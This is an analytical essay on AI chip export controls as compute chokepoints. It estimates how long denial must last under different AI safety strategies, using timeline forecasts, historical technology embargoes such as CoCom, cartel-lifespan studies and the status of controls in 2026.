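# How long compute chokepoints must hold under different AI safety strategies

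## What is a compute chokepoint, and what counts as holding long enough?

A compute chokepoint is a stage of AI chip production controlled by so few suppliers that they can cut off a buyer. Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run AI models, and most of it comes from specialised chips in data centres. A handful of firms in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea control the chokepoints. Since 2019, the governments of some of these countries have used this control to keep advanced chips, and the machines that make them, from China. Denial means withholding chips, chipmaking tools or computing services from a state or group. The denial coalition is the group of supplier states whose joint export controls make denial work.

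Governments single out compute because the other ingredients of AI are hard to withhold. Algorithms and know-how leak, but *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan 2025) points out that compute is physical and comes through a narrow supply chain. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari 2026) adds that outsiders can detect large training runs because they draw a lot of power, and can measure compute by counting arithmetic operations, which gives a rough proxy for what a model can do.

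Four AI safety strategies rely on denying compute to some actors. The first is to gain time for alignment research, the work of making AI systems reliably do what people intend, since developers well ahead of their rivals can slow down to do it without being overtaken. The second is to support a pause, an enforced halt or ceiling on the development of more capable AI, by limiting the chips available to states outside the agreement and to hidden projects inside it. The third is deterrence by sabotage, in which states threaten to wreck a rival's bid for AI dominance. Denial helps by keeping such bids few and easy to find. The fourth is to keep dangerous capabilities, such as help with building a biological weapon, from spreading widely before defences exist. These strategies need denial to last for very different lengths of time, so whether the controls work depends on the strategy.

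### Making an AI chip

Nvidia, in California, designs most of the world's AI chips but owns no chip factory. Its engineers draw the circuits with software mostly from two other American firms, Synopsys and Cadence. The finished design then goes to a foundry, a factory that makes chips for other companies. TSMC in Taiwan nearly always makes the most advanced chips. The only other companies with factories nearly as advanced are Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States.

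The foundry builds the circuit one layer at a time on a silicon disc called a wafer. Machines coat the wafer with a light-sensitive film, project the layer's pattern onto it, wash away part of the film, etch the bare areas and deposit metal or insulator there. An advanced chip goes through this cycle for dozens of layers and spends months in the factory. Applied Materials and Lam Research in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan supply much of the equipment for coating, etching and depositing.

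Lithography, or projecting the pattern, is the hardest step for a newcomer because it sets how small the parts of the circuit can be. The older generation of advanced machine, immersion DUV (deep ultraviolet), shines light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres through a film of water that sharpens the image. ASML in the Netherlands makes most of these machines and Nikon in Japan makes the rest. One exposure cannot draw lines as fine as an advanced chip needs, so the factory splits the pattern of a layer into several coarser ones and exposes them in turn. This technique, called multi-patterning, takes immersion DUV down to about the 7-nanometre class, but it adds steps, slows output and spoils more chips. (The nanometre figure is a trade name for a generation of chips and no longer matches the size of anything on them.) EUV (extreme ultraviolet) machines use light of 13.5 nanometres and can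 draw in one exposure a pattern that takes immersion DUV several. Only ASML sells them, and chipmakers need them to produce the most advanced chips in volume.

China's largest foundry, SMIC, was selling 7-nanometre chips made without EUV by July 2022 at the latest. But US export controls held its output to the low tens of thousands of wafers a month, when it had planned for hundreds of thousands. *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*, a brief from the International Center for Law & Economics, draws these details from the analyst Gregory Allen, and the figures date from 2024. SMIC's case shows that a chokepoint tends to limit quantity and raise cost, so whether the target can make the chips at all is a poor measure of whether denial is working.

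A fast processor needs memory that can supply data quickly enough. High-bandwidth memory is a stack of memory chips that sits right beside the processor. SK Hynix and Samsung, both South Korean, make most of it, and Micron in the United States makes most of the rest. TSMC then usually joins the processor and memory in one package, which goes into a data centre with thousands of others.

### Chips, tools and rented computing

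A coalition can withhold three things: finished chips, the tools for making them, and remote use of chips in someone else's data centre. The United States began with tools in 2019. According to Egan, it added AI chips in 2022 and tightened the rules in each of the next three years. To reach foreign firms, it relies on the foreign direct product rule, under which it claims jurisdiction over goods made abroad with American technology or equipment. Rules on remote use came last, and Ansari describes them as proposals.

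Each kind of denial can fail in a different way. Chips are small and valuable, and a smuggler can carry them through a third country. A lithography machine is much harder to divert because it is the size of a bus and needs its maker's engineers to keep it running. But its maker has a strong reason to want the trade back, since customers in China accounted for 29% of ASML's sales in 2023, by ICLE's figures. Computing power can be rented without any hardware crossing a border. Ansari notes that export controls rely on somebody being able to check who uses a chip after the sale, notice when it is diverted, and stop a barred customer from renting the same power in the cloud, but the controls themselves don't provide for any of this.

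### The test

Denial can end in two ways. The coalition may break up, after C years, or at least cease to withhold the goods. Or the target may replace them with its own at commercial scale, which is substitution, after S years. Whichever happens first ends denial, but its effect goes on for a while longer, since the new supply has to reach data centres and turn into AI systems. Call that ramp-up time R. On the other side of the ledger, dangerous AI arrives after A years, and the strategy then needs N years to do its work. Counting everything from today, a strategy succeeds if

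min(C, S) + R ≥ A + N

The required duration, meaning the number of years from today for which denial must last, is then A + N − R.

Suppose C = 4, S = 9, R = 2 and A = 3. The coalition breaks up before substitution succeeds, so denial ends in year 4 and its effect ends in year 6. Dangerous AI arrives in year 3, which leaves three years. That is enough for a strategy that needs one year (N = 1) but not for one that needs ten (N = 10). Even if better diplomacy kept the coalition together indefinitely, substitution would end denial in year 9 and its effect in year 11, leaving eight years, which is still too few for the ten-year strategy.

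Ten years is a realistic figure for how long a compute chokepoint would need to hold. In the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040*, the United States and China agree to slow down and delay superintelligence by a decade. In Axios' *First look*, co-author Thomas Larsen describes spreading development over "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year.

R depends heavily on which of the three goods becomes available. A developer who can suddenly rent foreign computing needs only a contract and can start within weeks. One who can buy chips again needs perhaps 6 to 12 months to obtain and install them, then another 6 to 18 months to train and refine a model. New tools take longest, probably around five years, because a factory must install them, learn to use them and produce chips before any developer benefits. Developers may therefore benefit sooner from a control that fails later. If toolmakers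 resumed sales to China in two years and Nvidia did so in four, the tools would start to help Chinese developers in about year 7, but the chips would help them between years 5 and 6. The test therefore has to be run on each route and the earliest result used.

The formula leaves out two things. First, it treats denial as either on or off, but real controls leak. Egan writes that smuggling has already supplied China with advanced chips. A leak matters more to some strategies than to others: a few thousand smuggled chips make little difference to a contest between the world's largest data centres, but they might be enough for a small group to run one dangerous model. Second, denial weakens even while it holds. Algorithms improve, so a given capability needs less compute every year (Egan says the amount halves about every eight months), and a country with a fixed stock of chips can do more with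 it. The leaders get the same gains and keep using more compute as well, which helps a strategy that depends on staying ahead but not one that depends on nobody else reaching a fixed level of danger.

### When dangerous AI might arrive

People argue about A more than the other four quantities, partly because they mean different things by it. Dangerous AI has no agreed definition, so forecasters choose a milestone and predict when AI will reach it. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, uses two milestones. One is a superhuman AI researcher, an AI that a company would choose to use alone over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. The other is top-expert-dominating AI, which beats the best human experts at virtually every cognitive task.

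In November 2026 the group moved its forecast dates much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a superhuman AI researcher during 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows down, and give top-expert-dominating AI a 35 to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. Their biggest reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, had unusual access to the AI company Anthropic. It estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of what METR saw was also ambiguous.

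Lifland and colleagues extrapolate from there in several ways. Extending recent gains in research taste, or skill at choosing which experiments to run, in a straight line gives a superhuman researcher before the end of 2027. Projecting the speed-up reported by staff at AI companies gives mid-2028. The group's full model, restricted to the runs that match METR's figure, gives February 2027. These estimates are fairly close together, but they are hardly independent. The full model had also given less than a 4% chance of so large an acceleration by November, and the group has not yet worked out where it went wrong.

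Others read the same evidence more cautiously. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, accepts that AI research is speeding up but denies that superintelligence must follow. METR measured the automation of AI research, while people with long forecasts have usually expected the bottleneck to be elsewhere, for instance in gathering data from fields where success is hard to score. METR's findings don't contradict that view. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50%, but would be surprised to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028. He concludes that a plan is bad if it needs more time than this or has no fallback in case things take longer.

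*AI 2040*, which came out a few months before the November revision, assumes that superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments did nothing decisive. The AI Futures Project has since clarified that its forecasts in general describe the fastest technically feasible progress. That is the right convention for A, which should give the date in a world where the strategy has not yet been tried.

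*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports much later dates, from a survey the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May that year. The median expert gave an 80% chance that artificial general intelligence, or AGI, would exist before 2100. If it does, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events, said 2047. Part of the gap comes from the survey's definition of AGI, and a system could be very dangerous long before it met that definition. To qualify, a system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

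The rest is real disagreement, and the recent record favours the shorter forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic. The survey's median expert expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey had closed. Still, underestimating benchmark progress for 18 months does not show that a date of 2050 for something much broader is wrong.

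Short forecasts have also shifted. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and one of the AI Futures Project's leading authors, gave a median of 2028 in April 2025. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* records that his median had moved to December 2030 by January 2026. It was the end of 2028 again in the interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) published that summer, and 2027 in November. The milestones are not quite the same each time, but one well-informed person's estimate still moved by about three years in each direction within two years, which is as much time as the worked example left for N.

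The table changes only A and keeps that example's other values, so the effect of denial still runs out after six years. Times are measured from the end of 2026 and rounded to whole years.

| Forecast | Milestone | Year | A | Years left for N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 1 | 5 |
| AI Futures Project, *AI 2040* | Superintelligence, without intervention | 2030 | 4 | 2 |
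| Forecasting Research Institute, experts' 25% date | AGI | 2039 | 13 | None: denial lapses 7 years too soon |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters' median | AGI | 2047 | 21 | None: 15 years too soon |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts' median | AGI | 2050 | 24 | None: 18 years too soon |

The later dangerous AI arrives, the fewer years of denial remain for a strategy to use. Earlier arrival therefore helps all four strategies, but it may not be enough. Even if dangerous AI arrived tomorrow, the example would leave six years of denial, and a strategy that needs ten would still fail.

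### The quarrel over short and long forecasts

People who disagree about export controls are often disagreeing about A. ICLE compares the two sides. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in January 2025 for strict controls on chips because he expected extremely powerful AI by 2026 or 2027. Ben Thompson, a technology analyst, doubts the controls are worthwhile over a longer period. He argues that if the big advances are ten or more years away, China will probably have its own advanced chip industry by then, and the controls will have cost American firms revenue while giving Chinese firms a protected market to grow in. Dylan Patel, who analyses the chip industry, thinks the restrictions give China the long-term victory unless AI does something big in the short term.

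On short forecasts, the argument for denying China chips is that it couldn't run a good model at as large a scale, even though it may well copy one. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the training recipe for a superhuman AI researcher built in the near future, and perhaps the finished model too. But Patel argues that training by itself achieves almost nothing, and that the economic and military gains come from running the model at scale, which takes a great many chips. A country with the same model and a tenth of the chips gets about a tenth of the work out of it. Liang Wenfeng, who runs the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, has said that his problem was the ban on advanced chips, never money.

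Sceptics reply that a shortage of chips leads engineers to use them more efficiently. DeepSeek's engineers reprogrammed 20 of the 132 processing units on each of their weaker, export-grade Nvidia chips to get around a limit on how fast the chips could exchange data. DeepSeek later released a model competitive with one OpenAI had released about four months earlier. ICLE observes that this work takes engineers away from other tasks, a distraction American engineers don't face. Even so, the efficiency gains are real, and they are another way that denying compute becomes less effective while the chokepoint still holds.

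Thompson argues, in effect, that S depends on denial, because the longer the coalition withholds the goods, the more the target spends on replacing them and the sooner S arrives. Egan puts the contribution of China's national chip fund at close to $100 billion. It is unclear how much of that the controls caused, since Beijing set the fund up in 2014, years before anyone denied China an EUV machine. Controls probably bring S forward somewhat, which hardly matters if A is two years but may be their most important effect if A is twenty.

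China has a reason not to attack Taiwan as long as its economy depends on TSMC, and Thompson warns that cutting China off from TSMC weakens that restraint. This risk exists whatever the forecast, and a war over Taiwan would also destroy the chokepoint the policy depends on.

Thompson would sell China chips but withhold the machines that make them. This makes sense if dangerous AI is far off, because imported chips take customers away from Chinese chipmakers and the lack of machines slows those chipmakers down. If dangerous AI is close, nearly the opposite policy is needed. A new ban on chipmaking tools takes around five years to affect AI models, about as long as lifting a ban does. A ban that began today would therefore change little before 2031 or 2032, which is after the 2030 date in *AI 2040* and long after 2027. Anyone who expects dangerous AI that soon has to rely on withholding chips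 and rented computing, and on the tools the coalition withheld years ago, mainly EUV machines, whose absence already limits what SMIC can make.

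## How long have past coalitions kept technology from a rival?

Past attempts to keep a technology from a rival have lasted from five months to more than fifty years. They are the nearest precedents for C, the lifespan of the denial coalition, but only some of them ended because the coalition failed.

| Case | Start | End | Length | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American atomic monopoly | July 1945 | August 1949 | 4 years | The Soviet Union built its own bomb |
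| CoCom, the Western embargo on the Soviet bloc | November 1949 | March 1994 | 44 years | The Soviet Union had dissolved, and members disagreed about whom to control |
| CoCom's stricter China list | 1952 | 1957 | 5 years | Britain dropped it and other members followed |
| Gas pipeline sanctions, as applied to European firms | June 1982 | November 1982 | 5 months | Allied governments refused to comply |
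| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 1975 | Still running | 51 years so far | |
| START | December 1994 | December 2009 | 15 years | It expired, and New START replaced it 14 months later |
| New START | February 2011 | February 2023 | 12 years | Russia suspended it, three years before it expired |
| Iran nuclear deal | January 2016 | May 2018 | 2 years | The United States withdrew |

The United States held the atomic monopoly nearly alone, and from 1946 it kept its secrets even from Britain. Soviet scientists, with help from spies, ended the monopoly by testing a bomb four years after the Americans did. No ally had to defect, so in the terms of the test, S was 4 and C played no role.

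American sanctions on the Siberian gas pipeline lasted eleven months because allied governments refused to go along with them. In December 1981, after Poland's government imposed martial law, President Reagan barred American firms from supplying equipment for the pipeline, which would carry gas to Western Europe. The following June he extended the ban to the foreign subsidiaries of American firms, and to European firms making equipment under American licences. Britain, France, Italy and West Germany told their companies to fulfil the contracts anyway, and Reagan lifted the sanctions in November. The United States claims a similar reach over foreign firms today under the foreign direct product rule, and allied governments could resist that too.

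Supplier states formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group after India tested a nuclear device in 1974. The group has lasted longer than anything else in the table, yet Pakistan and North Korea both tested bombs during that time. A coalition can evidently last a long time without keeping the technology from its target.

START, New START and the Iran deal are weaker evidence, because they mainly limited the parties' own weapons or nuclear programmes rather than withholding goods from an outsider. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) uses them to estimate how long an American-Chinese agreement on AI might last, and concludes that the two countries should get what they want from it within a decade or two.

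### The institution, the ban and the gap

The longest completed case is CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. The United States and six European allies set it up in November 1949, and eight more states had joined by 1953. *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (Office of Technology Assessment, 1979) describes it as probably no more than a gentlemen's agreement. There was no treaty, members had no legal duty to obey, and every decision had to be unanimous. At first, American aid kept the allies in. In 1949 the United States gave Western Europe $6.3 billion, more than three times the value of the region's trade with Eastern Europe. By 1955 the trade was worth more than the aid, but the allies stayed in for another 39 years.

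CoCom lasted 44 years, but the Soviet Union did not have to wait that long for individual machines. In *Terms for Soviet access to Western computer technology*, the computer scientist John McCarthy (1988) put the wait at five years on average. CoCom restricted the newest computers, then lifted each restriction as the technology aged.

The length of CoCom's embargo list also gives some idea of the turnover. The list began with 86 items, reached 285 in January 1952 during the Korean War, and fell to 118 by July 1958, a net drop of nearly 60% in six and a half years. After that it changed much less, with 161 items in 1965 and 149 in 1976. But members kept rewriting the technical limits within each item, which the count doesn't capture.

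The list was also not a firm ban, because a member could ask to sell a listed item as an exception and the others nearly always agreed. In 1977 they rejected 31 of 1,087 requests. The United States objected to 30 of those 31, although American exporters were behind a large share of all the requests. The value of computers sold this way rose from $21 million in 1971 to $168 million in 1977.

The third lifespan is that of the technical gap, which still existed when CoCom ended. According to the CIA's *The USSR Confronts the Information Revolution*, Western experts generally thought Soviet information technology was five to ten years behind the West, or more. *High-Performance Computing* (Goodman, Levin and colleagues, 1994), by a team of American and Russian specialists, reported that Russian factories still could not reliably mass-produce chips with features smaller than 1.5 microns and had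 not made a single-chip processor as dense as Intel's 386. The team presented this work in December 1992, when the 386 was seven years old.

A five-year ban on selling each new machine to a rival can keep the rival about five years behind indefinitely, as long as the machines keep improving and the rival can't make its own. Each year the rival gets what Western customers had five years earlier, but by then those customers have moved on to better machines. This is enough to stay ahead, but it delays the rival from reaching any fixed level of capability by only five years.

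It is unclear how much of the gap CoCom caused. McCarthy thought the Soviet Union's own restrictions did more damage, because they limited its engineers' travel and kept foreign suppliers from setting up service organisations inside the country. *Minding the Gap* (Cappiello, 2010) describes Soviet computing in the late 1950s as a real challenge to the West, and attributes much of the later decline to a 1967 Soviet decision to import and copy Western computers instead of developing its own. Pressure from America's allies had loosened the controls somewhat during the 1960s, but the gap still widened.

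In *Building on the Basics*, Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995) judge the controls more favorably, calling them "effective beyond reasonable expectations". They know of few cases in which a hostile state secretly obtained and used a powerful Western computer. Both views can be right. Few machines got through, and Soviet industry would probably have lagged even if more had. The weakness of Soviet industry is a reason to doubt that CoCom's success could be repeated against a more capable one.

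### How CoCom relaxed its limits on computers

Until the mid-1980s, an American firm needed government approval to sell almost any computer to a communist country. CoCom had reviewed its control list in 1974 and 1975, and its members were still using that version a decade later. *U.S. Argues for Curb on Western Exports Of Personal Computers*, a *Wall Street Journal* story from January 1984, describes their dispute over the next list. The Pentagon wanted the restrictions to start with 16-bit machines like the IBM PC. Some allies thought those were already too common to control and preferred to start with the new 32-bit generation.

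The members compromised in 1984, and the new rules took effect on 1 January 1985. They sorted computers by the rate at which they processed data, as Mann (1985), in *Commerce Dept. Will Strengthen Monitoring of Computer Exports*, explains:

- Between 5 and 15 million bits per second, each member could sell at its own discretion and report the sales monthly.
- Between 28 and 48 million, the others had 30 days to review a sale and would normally favour it if the buyer was civilian.
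- Above 48 million, all 15 members had to agree, so any one of them could veto the sale.

Even American officials were unsure how parts of this worked, including whether an objection in the middle band amounted to a veto.

That same month the United States lifted export controls on the first wave of personal computers, between three and four years after IBM launched the PC in 1981. Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart attribute the change to the fact that manufacturers worldwide were making millions of small machines and selling them through countless shops, so no customs service could keep track of them.

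Further concessions soon followed. In January 1988 CoCom agreed to lift controls on some less sophisticated computers and enforce the remaining controls more strictly (Lachica and Browning 1988, *West Tightens Technology-Export Rules But Shortens List of Controlled Products*). In May 1990 the White House press secretary, Fitzwater (1990), announced an American proposal to free every computer with a data rate of up to 275 million bits per second, nearly six times the level at which the veto had started in 1985. Civilian buyers would get favourable treatment up to 550 million. According to Tech Monitor, CoCom freed most personal computers up to the 386 class from 1 July. The 386 chip had then been on the market for a little under five years, close to McCarthy's average.

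CoCom cut its control list by a third in June 1990 and then halved what was left, under an agreement that Fitzwater (1991) announced the following May. Most of the computers that American firms exported at the time no longer needed CoCom's approval. The members planned to have the new list fully in force by 1 September 1991, so the coalition had already given up about two-thirds of its controls when the Soviet Union dissolved that December. Much of this was a response to the Soviet bloc falling apart.

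Supercomputers had separate rules. In 1984 the United States and Japan, the only serious makers, agreed to coordinate their exports. At first they kept a list of the ten or so most powerful machines, and in 1991 they replaced it with a performance threshold in Mtops (millions of theoretical operations per second). The later figures in the table are American rules for Russia and China, which *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) sets out.

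| Date | Threshold (Mtops) | What it governed |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 | Definition of a supercomputer, agreed with Japan |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | The same |
| Early 1996 | 7,000 (military buyers 2,000) | Sales to Russia and China without a licence |
| February 2000 | 12,300 (military buyers 6,500) | The same |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | The same, for all buyers |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | The same |
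| March 2002 | 190,000 | The same |

The definitions changed, so the rows aren't strictly comparable, but the threshold rose nearly a thousandfold in eleven years, doubling about every 13 months. An ordinary desktop computer in 2004 ran at 6,000 to 12,000 Mtops, 30 to 60 times the 1991 threshold for a supercomputer.

Officials raised the threshold because ordinary processors kept catching up with it. The 190,000 Mtops level matched the performance of a popular server with 32 of Intel's new Itanium chips. In 1995 Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart estimated that the lowest performance a government could still control was 4,000 to 5,000 Mtops, given how small the machines were, how many existed and how many channels sold them. They expected that minimum to pass 16,000 Mtops before the end of the decade. Judging by the limit the government had set by August 2000, the forecast was good.

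Governments tended to make these changes late. Washington Monthly recounts that in 1993 a lower American licensing threshold was still 12.5 Mtops, although computer firms were about to mass-produce machines of up to 200 Mtops. Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart criticize officials for putting off each review until industry had complained enough. Such delays lengthen a ban, but planners would not want to rely on them.

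CoCom closed in March 1994. Governments still meet and compare lists under its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, but they no longer have the veto that let CoCom deny technology to rivals. A member may now sell something that another member has just refused to sell.

### What studies of sanctions and cartels find

Eight famous cases are a small and biased sample. Statistical studies cover many more, at the cost of resembling chip controls less closely.

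*Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007), the standard collection of sanctions episodes, covers 174 cases. Their length would be a misleading measure of how well coalitions hold together, because an episode can end when the target gives in, when the sender loses interest or when the allies defect, and only defection is a failure of C. Many of the cases also involve a single state acting alone. The American embargo on Cuba passed its sixtieth year in 2022, but most of America's allies traded with Cuba throughout, so its length doesn't show how long a joint embargo would have held.

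*A Story of Institutional Misfit* presents evidence that American sanctions last longer when Congress writes them into law than when a president imposes them by executive order. The executive branch issues most of the chip controls as regulations, so those controls are probably closer to the shorter-lived kind.

Cartels are a better source of numbers. Firms in a cartel agree to limit supply or keep prices up, but each is tempted to break the agreement and take the others' customers. A supplier state in a denial coalition faces a similar temptation. Connor (2011) finds that cartels last a median of 57 months and a mean of 82 (just under seven years). Global cartels last 57% longer than the average, or nearly eleven years. Levenstein and Suslow (2006), in *What Determines Cartel Success?*, reviewed many studies and found an average of about five years. Few cartels are average, though, because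 many collapse within a year and another large group lasts five to ten years.

These figures come mostly from cartels that the authorities caught. They leave out undiscovered cartels, which may have lasted longer, and cartels that collapsed within weeks and left no evidence. It is hard to say which omission skews the figures more.

Prosecution also shortens the lives of the cartels that do form. *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2011) found that cartels became significantly more likely to end after 1995, when competition authorities began pursuing international ones harder. No authority prosecutes governments for refusing to sell chips, so on this count a denial coalition should last longer than a cartel. But a cartel makes its members richer, while suppliers lose sales under export controls. This difference seems more important, because members of a denial coalition need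 some other reason to stay, such as fear of the target or pressure from an ally.

### From a mean lifespan to a chance of survival

A plan needs to know how likely the coalition is to last a given number of years, and a mean lifespan doesn't provide that directly. The simplest way to get there is to assume that the coalition faces the same risk of collapse every year, however old it is. If its mean lifespan is m years, its chance of surviving at least t years is

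e^(−t/m)

where e is about 2.718. With a mean of 5 years the risk of collapse is about 18% a year. The coalition has a 55% chance of reaching year 3 and a 14% chance of reaching year 10. With a mean of 20 years the yearly risk is about 5%, and the chances are 86% and 61%.

Choosing m is the hard part, because including or excluding two cases changes the estimate by about a factor of three. Together, the eight historical cases lasted about 134 years. Four ended because a party walked out or refused to go on: the China list, the pipeline sanctions, New START and the Iran deal. That is one breakdown every 33 years. Without CoCom and the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the same four breakdowns fall within about 39 years, or one every ten.

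| Mean lifespan | Where the figure comes from | Survives 3 years | Survives 5 years | Survives 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | Levenstein and Suslow's average cartel; McCarthy's average computer ban | 55% | 37% | 14% |
| 6.8 years | Connor's average cartel | 64% | 48% | 23% |
| 10.7 years | Connor's global cartels | 76% | 63% | 39% |
| 20 years | Between the two pooled figures | 86% | 78% | 61% |
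| 44 years | CoCom as an institution | 93% | 89% | 80% |

If coalitions last five years on average, a given coalition has only a 37% chance of lasting five years, because a few long-lived ones pull the average up. Three-year plans look reasonable on most of these figures. For an 80% chance of lasting ten years, the mean lifespan must be about 45 years, which is roughly how long CoCom lasted with the Soviet threat holding it together. All of these percentages concern C alone.

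### Is a constant risk realistic?

Connor's figures are consistent with a constant risk of ending, under which the median lifespan should be about 69% of the mean. His mean is 82 months, which implies a median of about 57 months, and he reports 57. But this checks only one ratio, and other patterns of risk could produce the same one.

One such pattern is a mix of fragile and sturdy coalitions, which fits the two groups that Levenstein and Suslow describe. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all coalitions have a mean lifespan of 2 years and half have a mean of 20. Then 54% survive to year 3, almost the same share as if all coalitions had a mean lifespan of 5 years. But 31% survive to year 10, more than twice the share with the single 5-year mean.

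In a mixture of sturdy and fragile coalitions, a coalition's age is evidence about which kind it is. The refusal to sell China EUV machines is now about seven years old. On these invented numbers, a coalition of that age would almost certainly be sturdy, with an 83% chance of lasting three more years and a 58% chance of lasting ten more. If the risk of collapse were instead constant and coalitions lasted 5 years on average, its age would make no difference, and the chances would still be 55% and 14%.

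The risk also changes with events. CoCom's list more than tripled between 1949 and 1952, as the Korean War began and continued. By August 1954, after the fighting had stopped, the list was about 40% shorter than in January 1952. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War?*, relations improved and American controls loosened during the 1970s before the trend stopped. The Carter and Reagan administrations then cancelled several sales of powerful computers, partly because of the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Other risks are tied to known dates. New START could not last beyond February 2026 without a new agreement, and the Iran deal ended 16 months after a president who opposed it took office.

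Assuming a constant risk is therefore good enough for a three-year plan, unless an election or an expiry date falls within that period. Over ten years, the assumption could greatly overstate or understate the risk. An alarming AI incident might unite the suppliers, as the Korean War did, while better relations between Washington and Beijing might weaken their cooperation.

### Which cases resemble chip controls?

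The obvious comparison is CoCom, an informal US-led group that withheld fast-improving civilian technology with military uses, even though most of its members would have liked to sell more of it. The Nuclear Suppliers Group has a similar purpose but must cover far more suppliers. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that each of the goods the group controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three. With so few suppliers, there are fewer governments to persuade, but each matters more. If the Netherlands alone resumed sales of EUV machines, the others could not restore the ban.

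The supercomputer arrangement between the United States and Japan looks like the closest parallel in CoCom's history to the controls on chipmaking tools. The two countries made nearly all supercomputers, in small numbers, and sold them to identifiable customers. The arrangement survived its first ten years only because the two governments kept moving the threshold. Finished AI chips have as few suppliers as supercomputers did, but the chips themselves are more like personal computers. Goodman, Levin and colleagues remarked in 1994 that ordinary processors were hard to control because tens or hundreds of them would fit in a suitcase. This suggests that controls on chips would last closer to five years, as the item ban did, and that the ban on tools would last longer.

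China is a harder target than the Soviet Union was. It is a much larger customer, so suppliers give up more by refusing to sell, which should shorten C compared with CoCom. It also has a capable chip industry of its own, while CoCom's targets spent decades failing to build one. Even a coalition as durable as CoCom might therefore not preserve the gap, because a rolling five-year ban keeps a buyer five years behind only if the buyer can't make the goods itself.

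## How firm are today's chip controls, and would tighter ones last longer?

The ban on EUV machines is the firmest of today's controls and has held for seven years. The rules on AI chips are much less settled, because Washington has tightened them, loosened them and tightened them again in under two years. The table shows where each control stood at the start of December 2026.

| Good | Denied since | By whom | Position in December 2026 |
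|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | 2019 | The Netherlands, under American pressure | ASML has never delivered one to China |
| Immersion DUV machines | 2023 and 2024 | The Netherlands | China can still buy some with a Dutch licence; a bill in Congress would ban them all |
| Other tools for advanced factories | October 2022; July 2023 | The United States; Japan | In force |
| Advanced AI chips | October 2022 | The United States | In force; Nvidia ended its licensed sales of the H200 in November |
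| High-bandwidth memory | December 2024 | The United States, which also claims authority over South Korean makers | In force |
| Rented computing | November 2026 | The United States | In force above a threshold |

Since 2019, the Dutch government has blocked EUV exports to China without announcing a ban. After American lobbying, it let ASML's licence to ship a machine there lapse, and it has not granted another. In October 2022, the United States barred the sale to China of advanced AI chips and of tools for the country's most advanced factories, and forbade Americans to help run those factories without a licence. According to ICLE, it widened the rules in October 2023 and December 2024. The 2023 changes were partly a response to Nvidia, which had slowed the links on its best chips to just under the limit. Cornell Policy Review's *Chips and Consequences* describes how officials then replaced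 the single benchmark with several measures of computing capacity.

Japan began requiring export licences for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment in July 2023. The Netherlands did the same for ASML's more advanced immersion machines that September, and for two older models a year later. South Korea has largely left controls to the United States, whose rules cover Korean high-bandwidth memory and require Samsung and SK Hynix to get permission to bring tools into their factories in China.

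### The H200 and the new rule on rented chips

In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, which is as fast as the H100 and has more memory. The chips would pass through the United States so that the government could collect a 25% tariff on them. In July 2026 the American official in charge of export controls told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached the mainland and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). ByteDance and Tencent got their first deliveries in August, under import licences that Beijing granted case by case (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Even then, Nvidia forecast no data-centre revenue from China (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*).

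On 17 November Nvidia's acting chief executive said that the company would stop selling the H200 in China. Beijing had already been refusing most deliveries, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, attributes the refusals to Beijing's wish to build demand for Chinese chips. So for much of 2026, the Chinese government did at least as much as the American government to keep H200s out of China.

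Chinese companies could also rent Nvidia's chips in foreign data centres, but a rule that took effect on 19 November restricts this. The Commerce Department bureau that runs American export controls describes the rule as a way to stop customers from getting round the ban on shipments by using data centres in third countries (BIS, 2026).

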